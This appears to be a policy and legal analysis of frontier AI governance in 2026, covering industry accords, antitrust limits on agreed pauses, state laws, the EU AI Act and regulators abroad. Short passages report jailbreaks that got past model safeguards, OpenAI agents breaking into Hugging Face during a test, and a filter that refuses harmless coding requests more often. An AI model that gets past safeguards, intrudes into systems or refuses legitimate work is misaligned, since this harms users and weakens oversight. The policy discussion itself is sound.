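Six companies signed the 308-word White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Formally called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, it has four points centred on internal controls and independent audits, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The White House did not directly answer questions about how it would monitor the companies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*.

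Government officials met the signatories on 3 December to set deadlines, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists:

- By 31 December 2026, the companies are to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety. They are also to announce how they will introduce controls that keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways.
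- By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for those controls. They "will aim" to have an independent committee of the board meet by then to review compliance.

These deadlines make the accord easier to check, because outsiders can ask each company in January who its auditor is. They will learn much less about the quality of the audit. Graham Steele, a former US Treasury official, told the Los Angeles Times that companies can put pressure on the evaluators they hire. Sarah Myers West, a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said companies' voluntary commitments under President Biden had included specific guidelines for tests and transparency reports, which the accord lacks.

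The FTC, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, can act against companies that deceive the public. A company that advertised an audit and never held one might face a case. But the case would punish the false statement, and a company could avoid the risk by promising less. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, sees the accord as a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation but thinks it leaves other questions open.

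### The planned standards body

In July 2026, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis called for a federal organisation to test the most powerful models before release. Industry would fund it so that it could afford skilled staff and enough computing power, according to Taha's *AI Safety Fears Rise As OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Work On Self-Regulatory Body*. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies were discussing a standards body before Amodei published his September essay. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

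Google, OpenAI and Anthropic at first wanted federal oversight of their planned standards body, but they decided to proceed without the government after a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. Stan (2026) reports these details from unnamed sources in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* and cautions that her outlet had not verified them. The body would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. The companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, but no reliable report of a launch had appeared by 4 December.

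The companies modeled the plan on FINRA, but no law would require AI companies to join. In that respect, the Standards Authority would be more like the chemical industry's Responsible Care program. The Authority could gain influence if insurers, large customers or governments began to require its certificates.

Companies have continued to endorse general principles. On 4 December, executives from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon attended a reception at which King Charles III launched the Dumfries House Principles for AI. One principle is that developers and deployers should share "proportionate responsibility" for foreseeable harms. The principles are not meant to shape a future regulatory system, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

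### When an agreement between competitors is illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". A court deciding whether an arrangement between AI companies breaks it would work through several questions:

1. Did the companies agree on something? A company that delays a model for its own reasons has not made an agreement, even if it hopes its rivals will follow. Courts can infer an agreement without a signed contract, but similar behaviour is not enough by itself.
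2. Does the agreement restrain competition, for example by limiting what the companies sell or when?
3. Is it of a kind that courts always condemn? Agreements to fix prices or divide up customers are illegal *per se*, meaning that the court does not consider the reasons for them.
4. If not, do its benefits to competition outweigh its harm? This test is called the rule of reason, and most agreements between competitors fall under it.

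Under the rule of reason, AI companies could present evidence that a delay made their products more reliable, but a court applying the *per se* rule would not consider it.

Agreements to limit output are usually illegal *per se*, as the Supreme Court explained in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), a case about televised college football. The Court instead applied the rule of reason to the NCAA, because a sports league cannot exist unless its teams agree on some rules, but it still struck the restriction down. AI companies would find it hard to make the same argument for the rule of reason, since each can build and sell a model without help from its rivals.

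Even under the rule of reason, courts would not automatically count safety as a benefit. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument a "frontal assault" on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Congress had decided that competition was good for the public, and the engineers could not justify their agreement by claiming that competition was harmful in their profession. An AI company that says competition makes its industry unsafe makes a similar argument.

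The first question leaves some room for cooperation, because companies can watch each other and respond without agreeing to anything, as the labs do in the repeated game. But they need to know what their rivals are doing before release and what counts as a breach, and both are difficult to establish without talking.

### Why sharing findings is easier to defend

Suppose one lab discovers that a certain prompt gets past its safeguards and tells its competitors. They can then repair their own models, which gives customers better products. The labs still compete, because each decides alone what to build, what to charge and when to release it.

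In 2014, the FTC and the US Department of Justice accepted this reasoning for cybersecurity. They said that companies were unlikely to break antitrust law by exchanging properly limited technical information about threats. Such information includes signs of an attack and ways to defend against it, but not prices, costs, output, customers or business plans. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* considers the statement a useful model for AI but warns that it doesn't necessarily cover coordination on the pace of development or the timing of releases.

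Current and former officials have taken a similar position. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, said any frontier lab with a concern "would get a meeting". Jonathan Kanter, who led the division under Biden, said legitimate safety and security work needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, also said the three companies do not need a waiver to talk about safety, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

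The boundary is less clear in practice. If two labs test each other's unreleased models, each learns how capable the other's next product is and perhaps when it will go on sale. To avoid this, they could use an outside tester that shares only the safety findings. Incident reports could likewise describe a failure without revealing the release schedule of the model that caused it.

### Felstead's analysis of an agreed pause

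Agreeing to delay models is much riskier. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, examines a scheme that the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed. It would work like this:

1. Testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the other developers.
3. The others stop developing similar models.
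4. Researchers investigate the danger and look for a way to reduce it.
5. Work resumes once the models meet safety thresholds that the developers defined in advance.

The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves. Felstead discusses three versions:

| Version | What binds each lab | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Nothing except public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
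| Shared auditor | A separate contract with an auditor that runs the tests and triggers pauses | Moderate, because one lab's failed test still stops work at the others |
| Formal agreement | A promise to the other labs | High, because a court could treat it as an output limit and condemn it *per se* |

The voluntary version carries the least legal risk but is also the least effective, since each lab can carry on if it doubts that the others will stop. An effective scheme needs a firm commitment, a duty to notify, a way to verify that everyone has stopped and consequences for a lab that hasn't. As Felstead points out, these features would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed and what its terms were.

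He thinks a court might be more lenient than it was with the engineers, because an AI catastrophe would mostly harm people who never bought the product. But a company's lawyers also have to consider the cost of going to court to find out. A plaintiff who wins an antitrust case can collect three times the damages, other customers may then sue, and state attorneys general can bring cases even if federal officials don't. In the earlier example of two labs, an expected legal cost of more than 5 would make an agreement to test worse for them than racing.

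Other lawyers are more optimistic. David Lawrence, a former policy director at the antitrust division, argues that an agreement to prevent a catastrophe increases output in the long run. He also thinks the doctrine of ancillary restraints would protect it, because courts are more tolerant of a restriction that supports a legitimate joint project than of one that stands alone. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies hurt themselves by asking for a slowdown. They could have emphasised joint safety procedures and treated delayed releases as a consequence, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*.

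That advice may help with some agreements, but a court would look at what the companies had promised. A rule that no lab may release a model before it passes a particular test is easier to connect to a safety project than a rule that every lab must wait six months. OpenAI's November proposal for shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans would be harder to defend if the labs adopted it by themselves, because it would cap the quality of their products.

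Competitors can also violate antitrust law by agreeing to limit how much they improve their products. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they worked together on cleaner exhaust systems and then agreed not to do better than the law required. A joint AI safety standard would therefore have to be a minimum that any company was free to exceed.

### The lawsuit over the September statements

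A court may have to decide whether the companies have already made an illegal agreement. On 18 September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, which owns xAI's Grok models. They claim that the four companies agreed to slow down, which would reduce the value of paid AI subscriptions (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs want to represent other subscribers across the country and are asking for triple damages and a court order.

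The complaint relies on public statements and press reports. On 12 September Amodei called for a slower pace and said the government would need to grant a narrow waiver for some safety conversations. Altman, Musk and Hassabis expressed support. Altman then said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work, and Lehane confirmed that the labs had been talking for several weeks. The plaintiffs argue that the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that they treat Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew of the legal risk.

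The plaintiffs still have to show that the companies agreed to do something. Supporting the idea of a slower pace does not commit anyone to a date or a limit. The companies' later behaviour may help their defence, since they mostly did not match each other's restraint.

The case was still at an early stage in late October, when the two sides were arguing over whether SpaceXAI could separate its part of the case and take it to arbitration (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). Even if the companies win, the lawsuit shows that an executive who publicly endorses a rival's proposal can end up in court within a week.

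### Ways to make an agreement legal

The government could reduce the risk in several ways:

| Remedy | Who has to act | Could it cover an agreed pause? | Would it stop private lawsuits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New guidance on cooperation between competitors | Justice Department and FTC | Partly, by saying when they would apply the rule of reason | No |
| Business review letter | Justice Department, if companies ask | Only the plan that they submit | No |
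| Amended law on joint research | Congress | Yes, if it allowed limits on output for safety | No, but it would reduce damages |
| Exemption like the one for cybersecurity | Congress | Only if it went beyond sharing information | Yes, for whatever it covered |
| Law requiring a pause | Congress | Yes | Mostly, because the companies would be obeying a law |

Guidance could come soonest. The Justice Department and the FTC issued guidelines on cooperation between competitors in 2000 and withdrew them in December 2024 as outdated. By July 2026 the agencies were working on replacements, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). The new guidelines could describe safety work that the agencies would not challenge. But guidelines only explain how federal officials intend to enforce the law, and neither courts nor private plaintiffs have to follow them.

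Companies can ask the Justice Department whether it would object to a specific plan, and the department answers in a business review letter. Anthropic and its rivals could submit the text of a pausing agreement for this kind of review. Doing so would take more effort than relying on general guidance, and a favourable answer would not stop consumers or the states from suing.

Congress could offer more protection. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason, and limits plaintiffs to recovering their actual losses instead of triple that amount. But it excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead suggests allowing such agreements when companies can show that the restrictions reduce a specific danger, as long as the process is transparent, temporary and open to review. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm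 Holland & Knight, also describes the current law's protection as only partial.

Under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, companies can exchange information about cyber threats without violating antitrust law. Congress could extend this protection to AI safety findings. That would encourage companies to report near misses to each other, but it wouldn't by itself allow them to agree on a delay.

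The waiver that Amodei requested is harder to classify because he did not specify a law. Federal agencies can decide not to sue, but without an act of Congress they generally cannot stop a customer from suing. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that by October, AI companies had asked both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want new regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* (PYMNTS) reported that lawmakers and smaller technology companies also had doubts.

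### Why joint self-regulation depends on government

The companies probably cannot make a binding agreement to slow down without the government's help. Under current law, they can share safety findings, publish frameworks and pause individually, but they take a serious legal risk if they promise each other to delay models and punish companies that don't.

The companies need less from the government than a full regulator. Congress could pass a narrow antitrust exemption without hiring anyone who can test a model, and the Justice Department's existing lawyers could review a proposed agreement. If the main obstacle is a shortage of technical staff, an exemption could therefore arrive years before a capable agency, but political opposition would delay both.

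If an exemption let the companies coordinate, somebody would also have to check that they were discussing safety and not prices. Felstead wants conditions that would stop companies from using a pause as cover for ordinary collusion. The more technical those conditions were, the more expertise the government would need to enforce them, and the less time an exemption would save.

Amodei no longer relies on voluntary coordination. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a republished Axios article, reports that he wrote in his November essay that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". A mandate would also remove most of the antitrust problem, since companies that stop because a law requires it have not conspired. But it would be external regulation, which joint self-regulation was supposed to replace.

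### The case for a self-regulator with legal powers

As a compromise, Thomas proposes a self-regulatory organisation for AI under government supervision. Congress would create a new agency and require every company above certain thresholds to join an industry body. The thresholds could depend on computing power, revenue and research spending. Thomas would make the Frontier Model Forum, which already brings most of the companies together, that industry body.

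Each company would have a seat on the board alongside independent directors approved by the agency. The body would write safety rules and could fine a member, suspend its model or, in extreme cases, ban the company from operating. The agency would have the final say over rules and penalties, partly because the US Constitution limits how much power Congress can give to a private organisation.

Thomas gives the example of a model that scores above a set threshold on a test of biological risk. Its developer would have to run further tests and submit the results before release. If the results were inadequate, the developer would have to improve the safeguards or keep the model off the market. If it released the model anyway, the body could suspend it, and the agency could go to court if the body did nothing.

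This design could do well on several tests of a capable regulator. Experts from the labs could help write the rules, so the body would have better information than an ordinary agency. It could pay market wages out of members' fees. Minor rule changes, such as an updated test, could take effect immediately, while larger ones would go through public comment and agency approval within months. A company could not leave to avoid a rule. Acting under a federal law would also protect members from antitrust claims over the common standards. The body would still have no authority over developers that operate entirely abroad.

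Thomas believes the idea could pass Congress because companies would help write a single set of national rules, and safety advocates would get rules that can be enforced. He may be right, but Congress had not passed any such law by early December 2026, and it would still have to create and staff the supervising agency. Thomas overstates the pressure on Anthropic when he writes that competition left it "no choice" but to weaken its policy. Anthropic said at the time that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

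Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, also favours independent standards and audits but doesn't want a regulator that the White House controls. Thomas's body, funded by its members, might be better protected from political pressure than an ordinary agency, but it would be more exposed to pressure from those members. It would have perhaps a dozen members, while FINRA has more than 3,000, so it would lose much of its income and expertise if one of the largest refused to cooperate.

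### The cartel objection

Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accuses the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agrees that AI needs guardrails, and Cohere signed the Seoul commitments, but he objects to letting "a small group of commercially aligned companies" write the rules under an antitrust waiver. Cohere competes with those companies, so it has a commercial interest in the outcome too.

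If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to delay their models, their customers would lose out, but Cohere would have a chance to catch up. A safety standard could hurt Cohere if governments and large companies bought only certified models, because the three labs could choose tests that they had already built and that a smaller company could barely afford. Gomez's objection is therefore much stronger against the planned Standards Authority than against a pause that binds only those three labs.

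A joint pause in training might raise the labs' profits for a while, because they could save billions of dollars on computing power and keep selling their existing models without worrying that a rival would release a better one. So the labs can't prove their good intentions by arguing that a pause would hurt them.

One reply to Gomez is to apply the rules only to companies that train the most powerful models. Thomas argues that compliance costs hardly matter to a company that spends billions on a model. This answers Gomez only if the threshold stays high. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, has warned that large labs could absorb fixed costs that would be unworkable for businesses with many small custom models. But exempting small models completely would leave a gap, because people can download some of them and remove their safeguards.

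Independent directors, public comment and a supervising agency could also make it harder for the largest companies to write rules for their own benefit. The history of finance suggests that these safeguards help but are not enough. In 1994 researchers discovered that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept their profit margins wide. The dealers already belonged to a self-regulatory organisation under SEC supervision. The SEC responded by requiring more outsiders on the organisation's board.

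Kanter and others would answer Gomez by refusing the antitrust waiver, since companies can already cooperate on genuine safety work. Without a waiver, a smaller rival that suspects collusion can still sue. This answer works well for shared research and incident reports, but it leaves companies unprotected if they agree to delay a dangerous model.

The three labs could meet part of the objection without a change in the law. They could give smaller developers and independent experts votes in the Standards Authority, publish its draft standards for comment and let any company that passes the tests obtain a certificate. They would lose some control, and they would still need the government's help before they could safely agree to slow down.

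## What public regulators can do today

AI companies need the government's help even to agree among themselves, and public rules work only if a government can enforce them. Public authorities already have more power over frontier AI than skeptics usually suggest. The US Commerce Department took two of Anthropic's models offline in June 2026 with one letter, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August. But few authorities can test a model before release without the company's consent, and the main US testing body is very small.

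That body is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until the second half of 2026. The table shows general powers over frontier models as of early December 2026 and leaves out rules for particular uses, such as medical devices.

| | Demand information | Test before release | Block a model | Fine | Technical staff | First use |
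|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal government | Yes, in a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigation | Only by agreement | Yes, through export controls | Yes, for breaking export controls or an FTC order | CAISSI, on $10 million a year | Information 2023, tests 2024, block June 2026 |
| California | Yes, mainly through required reports | No | No | Up to $1 million per violation | The law creates no testing staff | Reports since January 2026, no confirmed fine |
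| New York | Yes, from January 2027 | No | No | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | New office in the state's financial regulator | Not yet in force |
| Illinois | Yes, from January 2027, with outside audits from 2028 | No | No | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | State emergency agency and private auditors | Not yet in force |
| European Union | Yes | It can evaluate models, but release needs no approval | Yes | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | AI Office, about 125 staff in 2025 for all its work | Powers since August 2026, no confirmed use |
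| United Kingdom | No general power | Only by agreement | No general power | No general power | AI Security Institute, on about $80 million a year | Tests 2024 |
| China | Yes | Yes, for services open to the public | Yes | Yes, under data and cybersecurity laws | No reliable public count | First approvals August 2023 |

### The order that took two models offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners for defensive security work. Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. On 12 June the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it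 shut off both models for everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

According to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, the Commerce Department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The department regularly sends private letters of this kind about chip sales to China. But Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) called the breadth of this order unprecedented and criticised the government for not publishing its reasons.

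Anthropic and the administration disagreed about the danger. Anthropic said every model it tried, including much weaker ones, could reproduce the one working exploit in Amazon's report. The administration accused Anthropic of recklessness, and Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full hacking abilities. No public standard existed for deciding who was right. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) quotes Hashim, who objected that the order did not rest on a formal testing process or an agreed threshold.

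The department lifted the controls on 30 June. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but refuses harmless coding requests more often. *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (NDTV Profit, 2026) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model.

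So the US government can stop a release within days, without a new law. But export controls are a poor tool for AI safety. The order restricted who could use the models, and Anthropic could legally have kept serving Americans if it had been able to identify them. The order also gave other companies little idea of how to avoid a similar one. Anthropic has since begun drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score how much ability a jailbreak unlocks, how many tasks it works for, how easily an attacker could use it and how easy it is to find. The scale could give officials the threshold they lacked, although the companies would be writing it.

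### A national testing centre with $10 million

Ten days before that order, President Trump signed a separate executive order asking companies to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before wider release. An earlier draft asked for 90 days. US security agencies use a classified benchmark to choose which models qualify. Companies can refuse, and the executive order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The administration completed the testing framework in August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). It had not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders could not check what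 the tests covered.

CAISI has voluntary testing agreements with at least five companies. OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had joined by June 2026, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. The centre therefore sees some models before release, but companies can legally decline to take part.

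CAISSI's budget is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent as much on computing power and infrastructure roughly every two hours as CAISSI receives in a year. If each expert cost $400,000 a year in pay, equipment and office space, $10 million would cover 25 experts and leave nothing for computing.

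The centre has also been unstable. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has been acting director since. By August the centre had stopped publishing its reports on the safety of AI systems, and Congress was asking why.

Two former officials told the Associated Press, in a report carried by ABC News, that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that findings could be softened to please the industry. Others think the arrangement could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, citing coordination problems with the Commerce Department, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White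 House*. A House committee had approved a bill in June to establish the centre in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would make the centre harder for a president to abolish, but would not by itself give it the power to inspect a model.

The FTC can already compel companies to hand over documents, and it sent OpenAI such a demand in 2023. After the White House Accord was signed in September 2026, it confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies over possible dangers to consumers. But the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first offence. It typically negotiates an order and can seek penalties if the company breaks it. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also has to investigate the companies while helping to promote their industry, because he sits on Trump's Super Intelligence Force, a group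 that Trump said would keep the United States dominant in AI, according to the Los Angeles Times.

### What the state laws require

California has the oldest of the three state laws on frontier AI safety. SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must:

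- publish a safety framework and follow it;
- publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it;
- report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger;
- send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models.

The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. Under the law, a risk is catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

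Under SB 53, each company writes its own framework, and the law sets no minimum level of safety. Once a company publishes its framework, the state attorney general can seek a fine if the company does not follow it. This gives legal force to promises that companies previously made voluntarily. A company can still weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so the law would not have stopped Anthropic from withdrawing its promise to pause.

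New York's RAISE Act, which the state amended in 2026 to bring it closer to SB 53, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee the companies.

Illinois went further with SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026. It was the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Companies will also have to report certain incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury (Greenberg Traurig, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). The law takes effect in January 2027, but the audits are not required until January 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier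 AI*, 2026).

The Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security is in charge of the state's law. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) notes that the agency must consult the attorney general. Private auditors could supply some of the technical knowledge that an emergency agency lacks. But the companies choose and pay the auditors, so the state still needs people who can recognise a poor audit.

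Two other California proposals cover the outside certifiers and auditors who check AI companies. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would let the attorney general license private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would be voluntary, but certified developers would gain some protection in lawsuits over harm their models caused. That protection would encourage companies to accept outside scrutiny, but it could also encourage them to look for the most lenient certifier. AB 1405, from the same year, would require AI auditors to register with the state and follow rules on independence, and would set up a public system for reporting their misconduct. It would not itself require frontier companies to hire an auditor.

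### The fight over who makes the rules

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, SB 1047, was stricter than SB 53. It would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and set up the working group whose report shaped SB 53, as The New Republic's *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI* recounts. The audit requirement has since returned in Illinois, and members of Congress have proposed a shutdown power.

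Republicans in Congress then tried to stop the states from regulating AI at all. Preemption, when a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter, would leave companies with one set of rules, or with almost none if Congress removed the state laws without replacing them. In mid-2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to strip a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. An attempt to add a ten-year ban to the annual defence bill also failed.

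Transformer's *A deal not worth making* (2025) explained why a broad ban on state AI laws was hard to pass. It would probably need 60 Senate votes. Both parties accepted some exceptions, such as child safety, but Democrats would want more, and each addition would probably lose Republican votes. The article instead recommended a narrower bargain in which Congress would regulate frontier safety and preempt state law only on that subject.

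In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order aimed at blocking state AI rules. It directed the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states. But a president cannot repeal a state law, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later that month.

Political pressure had more effect in Utah. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier AI bill by Doug Fiefia, a fellow Republican. The bill had passed a House committee unopposed but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia later unseated a sitting state senator and plans to bring the bill back.

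In June two House members, a Republican and a Democrat, published a draft federal AI law that would have preempted state rules for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed it. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said at a debate on preemption (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, replied that conflicting state rules are especially expensive for small businesses. His argument is stronger against state laws on ordinary AI products than against frontier safety laws, whose main duties begin at $500 million in revenue.

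### Congress after the November 2026 elections

The draft led to the FRONTIER Act, which its sponsors introduced in July. The bill would require large developers to publish risk plans, undergo independent audits and report serious incidents, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It would also bar states from adding their own requirements in these areas.

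Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system. It covers systems that cost more than $100 million to train and earned the operator at least $500 million in the previous year. The department would have 90 days after the bill became law to write the rules.

Sponsors introduced the AI kill switch bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, but the bill might not have covered that attack. It applies to systems offered to others and to incidents outside structured tests, while the attack began in such a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out this gap. The gap matters because companies use their most capable models internally before they sell them.

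In November, Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The new Congress meets in January 2027. Lori Trahan, the Democrat who co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, is revising it to override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Her Republican partner on the bill, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes by the end of November.

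Democrats cannot pass a law alone, because under current Senate rules they need at least four Republican votes to overcome a filibuster. If Trump vetoed the bill, overriding the veto would take at least 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House if every member voted. Some Republicans support AI safety bills, and more than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI safety caucus.

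Lawmakers still haven't agreed on what to pass. Proposals include safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, incident reports and a kill switch, but lawmakers disagree about whether federal law should override state laws, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Some incoming committee leaders also oppose a special AI panel that would take work away from them. Nat Purser, who works for an institute that wants compulsory audits, told AP she was more optimistic than a year earlier because the public is more engaged and state laws are putting pressure on Congress.

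A federal law in 2027 is therefore plausible but far from certain. States may act sooner, since Democrats gained full control of six more state governments in November.

### What the European Union can do

The EU AI Act gives the European Commission stronger powers than any US state has. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document them and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can proceed in steps:

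1. Ask the developer for documents and other information.
2. Evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts, with access to the source code if necessary. It can do this if the information is inadequate or it needs to investigate a serious risk.
3. Require the developer to comply with the law or reduce a serious risk.
4. Restrict the model's sale, or have it withdrawn or recalled.
5. Fine the developer for breaking the rules, giving false information, refusing access or ignoring a required measure.

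On paper, the EU's rules avoid the main weaknesses of the American system. The European Commission can examine a model without the company's consent, and it can order a remedy without claiming that the model is an export. But companies do not need its approval to release a model, so it may be evaluating one that millions of people already use. Companies also have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the EU market before August 2025 into compliance.

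Staffing may be the harder problem. The Commission's AI Office had about 125 employees in 2025, but they also worked on research funding, industrial policy and other parts of the Act. The office can hire outside experts, but it has to compete for them with the companies it regulates. By early December the enforcement powers were four months old, and it was too early to tell whether the office would use them against a large developer.

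European regulators can also act under older laws. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority forced OpenAI to suspend ChatGPT in the country for about four weeks. It let the service resume after OpenAI added privacy information and an age check. The authority had a clear law to apply, so it did not need to measure how dangerous the model was.

### Britain's experts and China's approvals

The UK has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Its AI Security Institute has a larger budget than CAISI and staff skilled enough to get around GPT-5.5's safeguards within hours. But it has no legal power to obtain a model, delay its release or make a company fix a problem, so it could not make OpenAI wait for a test of the final version.

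China requires public generative AI services that could influence public opinion to pass a security assessment and register before launch. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, approved the first group, including Baidu's Ernie Bot, in August 2023. It can order companies to suspend services, and in 2022 it fined the ride-hailing company Didi roughly $1.2 billion for data violations.

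China's example shows that a government can review models before release without stopping an industry from growing. But its assessments focus heavily on political content, privacy and other harms from what a chatbot writes. A model could pass them and still help with a cyberattack. The rules apply to services offered to the public, so they may not cover a model that a company uses only for its own research.

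### What the penalties would cost

The largest fine under the EU's rules for general-purpose models is normally 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, or about 11 days' worth. For a company with $60 billion in annual revenue, that would be $1.8 billion.

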